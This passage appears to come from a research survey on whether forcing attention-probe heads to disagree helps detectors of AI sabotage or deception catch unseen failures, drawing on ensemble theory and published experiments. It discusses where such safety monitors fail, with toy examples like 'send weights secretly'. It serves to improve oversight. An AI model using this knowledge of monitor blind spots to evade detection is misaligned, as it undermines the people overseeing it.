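In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights reveal what a classifier relies on. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in output after deleting the word. In LSTM models, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In simpler models that processed each word on its own, it averaged between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the weaker correlation, because it lets every word influence every hidden state.

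They also searched for alternative attention weights, as different as possible from the originals, that left the prediction almost unchanged. In a negative film review, moving the model's attention from "waste" to "was" gave practically the same output. Recognising diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. A few words in those notes are reliable signs of the disease, and shifting attention away from them did change positive predictions.

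Brunner and colleagues explain mathematically why such alternatives exist. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, and if there are more tokens than coordinates in a value vector, many sets of weights produce the same sum. In the attention probe from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, each head reads just one number per token, so the new weights need only sum to one and give the same average. With $n$ tokens, that generally leaves $n-2$ dimensions of freedom. For example, replacing head 1's weights on "delete logs quietly" (0.665, 0.245 and 0.090) with 0.765, 0.045 and 0.190 leaves its output at 1.575.

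However, a head's weights cannot vary freely from text to text, because one query has to produce the weights for every text. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticises the proof for leaving this step out. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter had already made a similar objection to Jain and Wallace, who adjusted the weights separately for each text and detached them from the parts of the model that compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

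Their own experiment comes close to a diversity penalty. They trained a second model to match the first model's predictions while moving its attention away from the first model's, using the loss

$$L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions $\hat y$ and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention weights $\alpha$. The table shows the best models whose attention differed from the original by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale that ends at about 0.69.

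| Task | F1, original model | F1, second model | Difference in attention | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Film reviews, sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 |
| Film reviews, full (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 |

So training can make attention consistently different across a whole dataset while keeping predictions nearly identical. Training more strongly for different attention on the film reviews raised the difference to 0.615 and left F1 at 0.905. On the diabetes data, F1 fell to 0.690 at a difference of 0.646. This fits the exception that Jain and Wallace found, where only a few words contain the evidence and a model performs worse if it attends to others.

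Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless defended attention, based on a further test. They trained a simple classifier that saw each word without its context and had to use attention weights taken from another model. On full film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a second model trained to attend differently. The pattern was the same on SST but not on the anaemia data. Ordinary training had thus directed attention to words that are informative on their own. The second model had reached the same predictions by attending mostly to words that are not, presumably by using context stored in those words' hidden states.

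This may be the dispute's most relevant finding for a diversity penalty, and both sides' experiments support it. Pushing attention onto new tokens can move a head from the word that carries a cue to another word that carries a copy of it. The evidence is limited, though, because Wiegreffe and Pinter explicitly rewarded identical predictions, which a diversity penalty doesn't do, and their second model could retrain its hidden states, which a probe can't. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but worked on classification, which is what a detector does. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) reports training attention away from chosen words, and Brunner and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as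 very small.

### Changing what a head reads

A more direct test of what evidence a head uses is to change the evidence and see whether the head's output changes. This test has two versions, which answer different questions.

The first version masks a position. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recalculated the output. For a probe head with output $o$, masking a token with weight $a$ and contribution $c$ changes the output by

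$$\frac{a\,(o-c)}{1-a}$$

A large attention weight is therefore not enough to show that a model's decision depends on a token. If the token's contribution equals the head's average, masking it does not change the head's output. The models that Serrano and Smith examined most closely usually attended to ten sentences or fewer. Masking the most attended sentence in these models left the decision unchanged in over 84 per cent of cases on every dataset.

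One reason is that the same cue can appear in several places. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in three sentences. Serrano and Smith therefore also masked items cumulatively, starting with the most attended, until the decision flipped. In LSTM-like models, the decision often didn't flip until most of the items were masked. It flipped much sooner in models that did not mix context, which suggests that the mixing had spread the cue across many tokens.

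The second version changes the text and reruns the language model, as Jain and Wallace did by deleting words. This removes the cue and any copies of it. In the earlier example, one head reads destruction from "delete" and the other reads it from the copy on "quietly". Masking "delete" alone leaves the second head's output at 2, but replacing "delete" with a harmless verb and rerunning the model reduces both outputs to 0. This shows that both heads relied on the same evidence.

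With the original toy heads, replacing "delete" with a word whose vector is (0, 0) lowers head 1's output by 1.00 and leaves head 2's unchanged. Replacing "quietly" in the same way lowers head 2's output by 1.15 and leaves head 1's unchanged. So the two heads rely on separate cues, even though their attention overlaps. An experimenter could make many such edits, list how much each one changes each head's output, and compare the heads' lists. If two heads' lists are nearly proportional, the heads are using much the same evidence, at least as far as those edits can show.

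Replacing a cue is usually better than deleting it, because a gap in the text may disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the cue. Replacement also lets an experimenter write texts whose wording and meaning point to different answers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests with misleading surface cues to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probes were right about the targeted attribute 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for classifiers that saw only the text. Those results are for whole probes, but the same requests could show whether one head follows the wording while another follows the meaning.

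Removing whole heads is a less reliable check than editing the text. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) predicted whether a model's answers were correct from how concentrated the attention was in each of the model's heads. When the 50 heads that mattered most to the classifier were dropped, its AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.872. The dropped heads had carried evidence, but other heads carried much the same evidence. If removing a head from a detector doesn't make it less accurate, the head may be idle or it may duplicate other heads, and we can find out which only by editing the text.

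Edits can only test cues that the experimenter has thought of. Two heads that respond identically to every edit might still respond differently to an unseen failure. Both heads might also miss the failure even if their responses to the edits differ.

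## What does ensemble theory say disagreement is worth?

Even if a penalty makes two heads use different evidence, the detector improves only if their disagreement makes the combined score more accurate. An ensemble is a group of models that predict jointly, usually by averaging their outputs, and ensemble theory gives an exact value for their disagreement. The theory predates attention probes but fits them surprisingly closely.

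### The ambiguity decomposition

The best-known result comes from Krogh and Vedelsby's *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). Suppose $M$ members predict $f_1,\dots,f_M$ for one input, $F$ is their average and $y$ is the correct value. Each member's error has two parts:

$$f_m-y=(f_m-F)+(F-y)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the members produces a cross term, which is $2(F-y)$ times the average of $f_m-F$. That average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. Rearranging the rest gives

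$$(F-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-F)^2$$

The left side is the ensemble's squared error. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second is the ambiguity, which is the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean. Ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never larger than its members' average.

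It can do much worse than its best member, however, and more ambiguity can make it worse still. Here are four pairs of predictions for a target of 1:

| Members | Average member error | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1.3 and 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The last three pairs each have four times the ambiguity of the first, but one pair's ensemble is worse than the first pair's, one is equally good and one is better. Increasing ambiguity lowers the ensemble's error only if the members' average error rises by less than the ambiguity does.

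A probability cannot exceed 1, so members that output probabilities can never overshoot on a harmful text. Their errors all have the same sign and cannot cancel, so on any single text the average is at best as good as the best member. The ensemble can beat every member only across many texts, when different members do well on different texts. Developers hope diverse heads will do this, but the ambiguity on a text doesn't show whether any member is right about it.

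Measuring ambiguity requires no labels, so an operator could compute it on ordinary traffic. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that high ambiguity guarantees a high average member error, since the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative. Low ambiguity does not guarantee a low error, because ambiguity is also zero when every head gives a novel failure the same low score. Krogh and Vedelsby also used ambiguity to choose training data. From 800 random inputs, they picked the one on which their five networks disagreed most and added it to the training set with its label. The ensemble learned markedly faster this way than from random examples. Disagreement can therefore be useful for deciding what to label, even if it doesn't improve the current score.

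### Bias, variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition describes one trained ensemble. Another decomposition, which Ueda and Nakano published in 1996, averages over training runs. Imagine training the same ensemble many times, with fresh samples of data and new random starting points, and recording its predictions for one text. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2021) write the expected squared error as

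$$E\left[(F-y)^2\right]=B^2+\frac{1}{M}V+\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)C$$

Here the bias $B$ is the gap between the members' average prediction over all runs and the correct value. $V$ is the average variance of a member's prediction from run to run. $C$ is the average covariance between two different members, which is positive if they tend to be too high or too low in the same runs.

Suppose there are eight members and $V$ is 0.04. If the members vary independently, $C$ is zero and the two variance terms add up to 0.005. If $C$ is 0.03, they add up to about 0.031, so averaging removes less than a quarter of the variance. If $C$ is negative, averaging removes more variance than it does when the members are independent.

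$B^2$ doesn't depend on $M$ or $C$, which matters because missing an unseen failure may be mostly a problem of bias. If heads trained on sabotage give low scores to deception in every training run, their errors hardly vary, so averaging cancels almost none of the error.

A diversity penalty would therefore have to change what the heads learn. Suppose that, for "send weights secretly" from the toy detector, both heads always learn destruction without a penalty and output 0. With a penalty, suppose one head learns destruction and the other learns secrecy, with chance deciding which. Each head then outputs 0 in half of the runs and 3.15 in the other half, so its variance is large. But when one head outputs 0 the other outputs 3.15, so their covariance is equally large and negative, and the variance terms cancel. The heads sum to 3.15 in every run instead of 0, and the entire improvement is in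 the bias. Most ensemble theory is about reducing variance, and it doesn't explain why a penalty should lead a head to learn secrecy.

### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao proposed negative correlation learning (NCL) in 1999 as a way to train ensemble members together. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, write its loss for one example as

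$$L_\lambda=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-y)^2-\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-F)^2$$

The first term pulls each member towards the correct value, and the second pushes it away from the ensemble's mean with strength $\lambda$. The name comes from the original form of the penalty, which multiplies a member's deviation from the mean by the sum of the other members' deviations. Since the deviations sum to zero, this product equals minus the square of the member's own deviation.

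Using the ambiguity decomposition to replace the second term gives

$$L_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-y)^2+\lambda\,(F-y)^2$$

Each member trains independently at $\lambda=0$, while at $\lambda=1$ the loss is only the squared error of the averaged prediction.

If two members predict $F+d$ and $F-d$, their loss is $(F-y)^2+(1-\lambda)d^2$. Their disagreement adds $d^2$ to the loss at $\lambda=0$, half as much at $\lambda=0.5$, and nothing at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=1.1$ the loss contains the term $-0.1d^2$, so the optimiser can lower the loss without limit by moving the members further apart, even though the ensemble's prediction never changes. Between 0 and 1, NCL only reduces the penalty on disagreement, and above 1 the training objective breaks down. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé et al., 2023) proves that the same breakdown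 occurs above 1 for practically any loss that can grow without bound, including cross-entropy.

### A probe already trains at λ = 1

Attention probes usually train on cross-entropy, for which Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, derived a version of NCL. It averages the members' logits, which for a detector are the scores before the sigmoid. The loss is

$$L_\lambda=\frac{1}{M}\sum_j D(p\,\|\,q_j)-\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_j D(\bar q\,\|\,q_j)$$

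where $p$ is the true label distribution, $q_j$ is member $j$'s prediction, $\bar q$ is the prediction from the averaged logits, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At $\lambda=1$ this is again the loss of the combined prediction.

A probe with summed heads fits this scheme exactly. We can treat head $h$ as an ensemble member with logit $H o_h+b$, where $H$ is the number of heads, $o_h$ is the head's output and $b$ is the probe's constant. The average of these logits is $\sum_h o_h+b$, which the probe passes through the sigmoid. Training the probe with ordinary cross-entropy is therefore NCL at $\lambda=1$, apart from any weight decay.

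Webb and colleagues also give the slope of the loss with respect to a member's logit. For a detector that predicts probabilities of harm, with label $\ell$, it is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left[(1-\lambda)\,q_j+\lambda\,\bar q-\ell\right]$$

At $\lambda=1$ the member's own prediction $q_j$ disappears, which leaves the shared correction described in the first section. This setting has the most diversity in the NCL scheme, but the loss doesn't penalize disagreement itself, and it rewards disagreement only when that improves the combined score.

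The ordinary loss thus already gives disagreement its full value on the training data, and the decomposition provides no reason to add more. An added bonus of the same form would mean training at $\lambda>1$, where the members diverge. A bounded bonus, such as a cosine or a capped distance, prevents this divergence but still gives up some fit to the training data for disagreement that doesn't improve the combined score there.

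If anything, the theory suggests rewarding disagreement less, by setting $\lambda$ slightly below 1. Each head is then trained partly as a detector in its own right, which prevents it from depending entirely on the others to correct it. This would also discourage silent heads, since a head with no output can't classify anything.

The remaining argument for a penalty is that many different probes may fit the training data about equally well, and a small penalty could select among them with little increase in training loss. The decomposition cannot rule this out, but we also cannot use it to predict whether the selected probe would catch more unseen failures, because the candidates all have about the same training loss.

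### More freedom to overfit

Reeve and Brown show that raising $\lambda$ has a cost. They measure an ensemble's flexibility by its effective degrees of freedom:

$$\mathrm{df}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(x_n)}{\partial y_n}$$

Each term measures how much the fitted prediction for a training example changes when that example's label changes slightly. A model that can fit every quirk of its labels has many degrees of freedom. In ordinary linear regression, the sum equals the number of parameters.

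The measure matters because Stein showed that, if the labels contain Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected true error equals the expected training error plus $\sigma^2(2\,\mathrm{df}/N-1)$. For example, with 1,000 training examples and a noise variance of 0.25, an extra 50 degrees of freedom add 0.025 to the second term, so the expected true error rises unless the expected training error falls by at least 0.025.

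Reeve and Brown then prove that, when each member is a linear function of fixed features, the ensemble's degrees of freedom increase at an accelerating rate as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. For example, if two members have one feature each, and the features have equal scale and a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives 1 degree of freedom at $\lambda=0$, about 1.26 at $\lambda=0.5$, and 2 at $\lambda=1$. An ensemble of 100 members with ten features each has 10 degrees of freedom at $\lambda=0$ and can have up to 1,000 at $\lambda=1$. Reeve and Brown call diversity "inverse regularisation" because regularisation normally makes a model less flexible.

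They make the link precise with Tikhonov regularisation, better known as weight decay. After a rescaling of the features, an NCL ensemble matches, up to a constant factor, a model trained on the combined error with a weight penalty of strength

$$\gamma=\frac{1-\lambda}{M^2\lambda}$$

With eight members, $\lambda=0.5$ corresponds to a strength of about 0.016, $\lambda=0.9$ to about 0.002, and $\lambda=1$ to zero. They also prove that whenever the labels are noisy, some $\lambda$ below 1 has a lower expected error than $\lambda=1$. But the gain can be negligible. On one dataset, the best value was only about a trillionth below 1.

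A probe with fixed attention weights has the structure these proofs require, because each head is a linear function of its averaged hidden states. A real probe also learns its attention weights and uses cross-entropy, so the theorems don't strictly apply. But Reeve and Brown estimated the degrees of freedom for ensembles of small deep networks and found that these also rise with $\lambda$.

This is a reason to be cautious about rewarding disagreement between outputs, particularly when a probe has few training examples and noisy labels. It applies less to penalties on attention weights, which restrict the weights the optimiser favours and might reduce the probe's flexibility instead of increasing it.

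### Diversity as one side of a trade-off

For a long time the exact results applied only to squared error. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended them to a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy. Leaving aside noise in the labels, their result is

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{average bias}+\text{average variance}-\text{diversity}$$

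For cross-entropy, diversity is the average divergence $D(\bar q\,\|\,q_j)$ from the combined prediction to each member's prediction. The loss of Webb and colleagues includes the same quantity. The equation requires a particular way of combining members, which for cross-entropy is averaging their logits. Averaging their probabilities instead produces a term that depends on the correct label.

Wood and colleagues warn that more diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same, even though diversity always has a minus sign. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* repeats the warning in 2026 and adds that measures to increase diversity often change bias and variance too, so the net effect on the loss isn't guaranteed.

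In the toy detector, for example, "send weights secretly" and "run backup silently" have the same vectors, although only the first is harmful. The table compares the twin-headed detector with the original, treating each head as an ensemble member, as described above.

| Text | Heads | Average loss of heads | Diversity | Loss of detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Twins | 2.13 | 0 | 2.13 |
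| Harmful | Different | 1.07 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Harmless | Twins | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Harmless | Different | 2.22 | 0.79 | 1.42 |

The small mismatch in the last row comes from rounding. The different heads have a diversity of 0.79 on both texts, since diversity doesn't depend on the label. They reduce the detector's loss by 1.85 on the harmful text but increase it by 1.30 on the harmless one, because there the heads' average loss rises by much more than 0.79. So we can't use a high diversity score to tell the new detection from the new false alarm.

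Diversity is also limited when all members have the same design and training procedure, as the heads of a probe normally do. Wood and colleagues prove that it then cannot exceed the average variance. At best, it cancels the variance and leaves the average bias. This nearly happened in their experiment with 30 decision trees that predicted house prices. The ensemble's error was 0.30, of which about 0.28 was bias. Members with different designs can have a combined bias below their average bias, but a penalty that treats all heads alike doesn't make their designs different.

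These results also help explain why experiments can make diversity look better than it is. When Wood and colleagues changed only the number of trees in an ensemble, diversity correlated with the gain in accuracy over an average member with an $r^2$ above 0.99. When they kept ten trees and changed their depth, $r^2$ fell to about 0.59, because bias and variance also changed. A diversity penalty changes the members, so it is closer to the second experiment.

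A detector has to either flag a text or not, and the theory is weaker for such yes-or-no decisions. Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of diversity on the error rate depends on the correct labels, however the members combine their decisions. Suppose three heads take a majority vote on a harmful text. If two flag it, their average error rate is one third but the vote is right, so the disagreement does no damage. If only one flags it, the average error rate is two thirds and the vote is wrong, so the ensemble does worse than its average member. The diversity hypothesis is about this second case, where one head detects what the others miss. A probe that sums its heads' outputs can still catch the text if that one head's output is large enough, but an equally large output on a harmless text can cause a false alarm.

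### Theory for shifted data

Guarantees about an ensemble's error on new data usually assume that the new data resemble the old. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, 2021) derives upper limits on an ensemble's error from its members' training errors and their measured diversity, assuming that training and test examples come from the same distribution. For majority votes, the limit is also loose. It is four times the squared share of members that are wrong, averaged over texts, so it exceeds 100 per cent on a set of texts that most members get wrong.

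*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies covariate shift, in which some kinds of input become more or less common but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Its models divide the input space at random. Their variance becomes a problem under severe shift, and the more severe the shift, the more members an ensemble may need to reach the best possible rate of improvement as training data accumulate. This supports larger ensembles, but the benefit comes from averaging many randomised members, and the theory contains no penalty that forces them to disagree. The rate of improvement is also of little use for predicting performance on a failure family with no training examples.

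*The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), which studies medical images from different hospitals, draws on a 2022 analysis by Ramé and colleagues of models whose weights are averaged. That analysis found that variance dominates the error when the distribution of inputs changes, so diverse models bring the largest gains. This is the most favourable theoretical argument for diversity under shift. It would apply to a detector whose heads give erratic scores to unfamiliar texts, but not if the heads were all confidently wrong.

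*DeepBooTS* (2025), which introduces a forecasting method for data that drift over time, states this limit explicitly. Averaging members with uncorrelated errors divides the variance by the number of members but does not remove a bias they all share. The paper nevertheless concludes that the ensemble's error on shifted data is lower than any single model's. That holds for members of similar quality but not in general, as the pair 0.9 and 0.1 shows.

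Another option is to change how the members are combined. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) observe in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* that standard ensembles often fail outside the training distribution. Their method chooses the combination that is least fragile when the distribution changes. It leaves the members as they are, so it can help only if a head already responds to the new failure.

### Training inputs and attention weights

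One gap between this theory and a diversity penalty on attention heads is that the ambiguity decomposition holds for any input, including an unseen failure, but training computes the penalty only on training inputs. Disagreement on those inputs may be a poor guide to disagreement on others.

*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) uses this by randomly changing a hidden layer of a trained network, then adjusting the next layer so that the outputs on a calibration dataset stay nearly the same. Repeating this produces an ensemble whose members agree on familiar data but can disagree on unfamiliar data. A penalty measured on the familiar data would score these members as almost identical.

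The heads' ambiguity can also rise without changing the detector's score. This happens if one head adds a constant to its output on every text and another subtracts the same constant. Jeffares and colleagues call this kind of cancellation learner collusion. Because the score stays the same on unseen failures too, the detector would still miss every one it missed before.

The other gap is that ambiguity measures differences between predictions, while many of the penalties measure differences between attention weights. Two heads that read the same cue from different words can have the same output, and then their ambiguity is zero. In the decompositions, attending to different tokens counts only if it changes the heads' outputs.

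Measuring outputs instead would close this second gap, but ambiguity, like the distance penalties described earlier, would still count a silent head as diverse.

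## Does forcing ensemble members to disagree help on unfamiliar data?

Ensemble theory does not settle whether forced disagreement helps on unfamiliar data, but researchers have tested it on ensembles of whole models. It could help in two ways, and an ensemble can succeed at either one and fail at the other. The combined answer could be right more often on shifted data, meaning data from a different source than the training data. Or the members could disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which would alert an operator to something new even if the combined answer is wrong.

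### Stories, encyclopaedia articles and photographs

The usual baseline is a random ensemble, in which developers train several copies of one network separately on the same data, with no diversity penalty, so the copies differ only by chance. This simple method is surprisingly hard to beat. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried a dozen ways of making language models in an ensemble differ more.

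Yunis trained ensembles of six small models on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories, and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but different topics. Some ensembles used a version of NCL that trains members one after another and rewards each new member for differing from the average of itself and a randomly chosen earlier member. Other ensembles gave extra weight to tokens that an earlier member had predicted badly or been uncertain about.

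A further method penalised similar hidden states, using a measure known as centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' centred hidden states for the same batch of inputs, the standard linear form is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ lists how similar each pair of inputs is inside one network, so CKA is the cosine between two such lists. CKA doesn't change if a network stores the same features in different neurons.

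The table gives the cross-entropy for predicting the next token on Wikipedia, where lower is better.

| Training method | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Random ensemble | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| NCL, Jensen–Shannon divergence | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| NCL, squared difference | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| NCL, correct token only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| CKA penalty | 7.69 ± 0.03 |
| Extra weight on an earlier member's errors | 7.66 ± 0.01 |
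| Extra weight where an earlier member was uncertain | 7.65 ± 0.03 |

Yunis found no significant difference between NCL and the random ensemble after trying penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10. Four variations on the CKA penalty had cross-entropies between 7.69 and 7.72. But all these ensembles predicted Wikipedia text poorly. A cross-entropy of 7.68 is equivalent to choosing among about 2,200 equally likely tokens, so the shift may have been too severe for a modest benefit to show.

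The CKA penalty did help with photographs. Yunis trained ten image networks on ten classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection, then used labels from CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, to fit a new linear classifier on the networks' features. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 29.8 per cent for the random ensemble and 35.7 per cent with the penalty. A single network four times as wide reached 25.1 per cent. The result shows that the ensemble trained with the penalty had learned more reusable features, but a detector facing an unseen failure has no labels with which to find them. A probe also can't add features to the frozen model it reads.

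To find out why the penalty failed on language, Yunis compared the models' gradients, which show how small changes to the hidden states would affect the prediction loss. In the image networks, the penalty changed both the hidden states and the gradients. In the language models, it made the hidden states less similar but left the gradients as similar as before. The language models' diversity was therefore cosmetic, much like that of attention heads that look at different words but respond to the same cue.

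In a simpler test, Yunis did get networks to use a neglected cue. Each input paired a handwritten digit with a photo, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Ordinary networks ignore the photo because the digit is easier to read. Yunis trained networks in rounds, and after each round barred later networks from using the three strongest directions in each trained weight matrix. Swapping the digits flipped nearly every prediction in early rounds. By the late rounds, swapping the photos produced an error rate above 60 per cent, so the networks had come to rely on the photos.

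The networks spent many rounds using finer and finer details of the digits before they used the photos. Similarly, Boxo and colleagues found dozens of perpendicular directions for one kind of deception. If a penalty only requires new directions, networks may go through many versions of the old cue before they use a new one. When Yunis treated all the weights as one long vector, the networks never learned the photos, because two long vectors can easily be perpendicular without differing in any useful way. The method also failed to carry over to the ImageNet test, where it scored 30.4 per cent against 29.8 for the random ensemble.

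### When disagreement costs accuracy

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) had already found that forcing ensemble members to disagree often makes the ensemble worse. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four diversity terms that could reward or penalise disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73 per cent of 86 ensembles of small networks. For large networks, it made 61 per cent of 134 ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29 per cent.

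One of the four terms matches the NCL bonus from the previous section, with strength $\lambda$. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5 per cent at $\lambda=0$ to 71.1 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 70.2 at $\lambda=0.9$. Slightly penalising disagreement, with $\lambda=-0.1$, gave 71.4 per cent. Abe and colleagues report the same pattern on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photos for ten familiar classes, but this is a much milder shift than a new failure family.

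Abe and colleagues argue that large networks are usually right and confident, which leaves no room for useful disagreement. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. If a penalty pushes one of them down to 0.5, the average falls to about 0.87, and it could not rise above 0.875 even if the other three became certain. Disagreement would do no harm if it occurred only on inputs the ensemble was about to get wrong, but a penalty cannot identify those inputs. When Abe and colleagues examined the test images on which the penalty had raised disagreement most, they found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

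It is unclear how far this applies to an attention probe. Probes are small, like the ensembles that improved, but the explanation depends on confidence rather than size, and a probe that separates its training data easily is also confident and usually right. However, a probe adds up its heads' outputs before the sigmoid, whereas Abe and colleagues averaged probabilities. Outputs of 9 and 1 have the same sum as 5 and 5, so the heads' outputs can differ in size without making the probe less confident. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may not hold for ensembles combined this way.

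Jeffares and colleagues studied the extreme setting $\lambda=1$, where members train together and are scored only on their joint prediction, as in an ordinary attention probe. They compared this with separate training for eight kinds of image network on ImageNet, and separate training was more accurate every time, by 4 to 14 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1 per cent accuracy when trained separately and 62.7 per cent when trained together.

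They blame learner collusion, the cancellation described in the previous section, because errors that cancel on the training examples may not cancel on new ones. Jeffares and colleagues tested this explanation on four regression datasets. They first removed each member's constant offset from the ensemble:

$$f_j^{\text{debiased}}(x)=f_j(x)-\left(\bar f_j-\bar F\right)$$

where $\bar f_j$ and $\bar F$ are the average predictions of member $j$ and of the whole ensemble. At $\lambda=1$, this typically removed about half the measured diversity while leaving the ensemble's predictions untouched. They then dropped random members at test time. The error rose sharply near $\lambda=1$ and barely changed at lower settings, which suggests that the jointly trained members depended on one another to correct their errors.

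In a separate image classification experiment, joint training also left a wider gap between training and test loss. The test data in all these experiments resembled the training data, so the results don't show whether cancellation is even less reliable on unfamiliar data, though it might well be.

A developer can apply the offset check to a probe by subtracting each head's average output before measuring disagreement. The results also support training each head partly as a detector on its own, in line with the theory. In most of these experiments the damage appeared only as $\lambda$ approached 1, so even a small move away from joint training might be enough to avoid it.

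### Agreeing on known cases, disagreeing on new ones

The penalties so far force members apart on the training data, where the right answers are known. An alternative is to leave the members free to agree there and make them disagree on unlabelled data from somewhere else. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a method of this kind called D-BAT:

1. Train a first model on the labelled data in the ordinary way.
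2. Train a second model on the same labelled data, with an added penalty for agreeing with the first model on the unlabelled data.
3. Add further models in the same way if wanted, then average them all or pick one.

For a detector, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of harm that the two models assign to an unlabelled text. The agreement penalty is

$$A=-\log\left[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\right]$$

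The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models give opposite answers if each draws its answer at random from its own predicted probabilities. If both models assign a probability of 0.9 to the same answer, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model assigns that answer 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

Suppose every harmful text in the labelled data involves both destruction and secrecy, and no harmless text involves either. A model can then classify all the labelled texts correctly using either cue alone. If the first model uses destruction, it flags an unlabelled text such as "delete old drafts" but not one such as "send weights secretly". The second model has to give the opposite answers on these unlabelled texts while still fitting the labelled data, and it can do both by using secrecy. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two binary cues. The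 proof requires unlabelled examples in which one cue appears without the other.

"Agree to Disagree" tested D-BAT on image tasks with two models per ensemble. In three artificial tasks, an easy cue predicted the training labels perfectly but was useless on the test data. Two further tasks were recognising tumours in tissue images from a new hospital and household objects in a new style of picture. The table shows the accuracy of the better model in each ensemble, chosen using validation data.

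| Task | Ordinary | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | Ordinary | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
| Digits beside clothes | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digits beside vehicles | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Tumours | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |
| Household objects | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |

The ordinary scores for coloured digits differ because the second version of that task uses only the digits 0 to 4. The gains are much larger than any in the NCL experiments, and some of them survive when the unlabelled data come from elsewhere. For coloured digits, the unlabelled images were the digits 5 to 9 in random colours, which included none of the test digits but separated colour from shape. So a developer may not need examples of the unseen failure, as long as the unlabelled data separate the cues that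 matter. In the vehicle task, though, the gain fell from 23 points to 8 when photos of animals and other objects replaced the cars and trucks.

The second model can also satisfy D-BAT's objective without learning anything useful. If the unlabelled data are easy to tell apart from the training data, it can copy the first model on anything that looks like training data and reverse the first model's answer on everything else. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature. For example, if all of a detector's unlabelled transcripts were much longer than its training texts, the second model could use length alone to decide when to disagree.

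Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, designed a similar method, DivDis, for several heads on top of one shared network. This is closer to the structure of an attention probe. The heads train together on the loss

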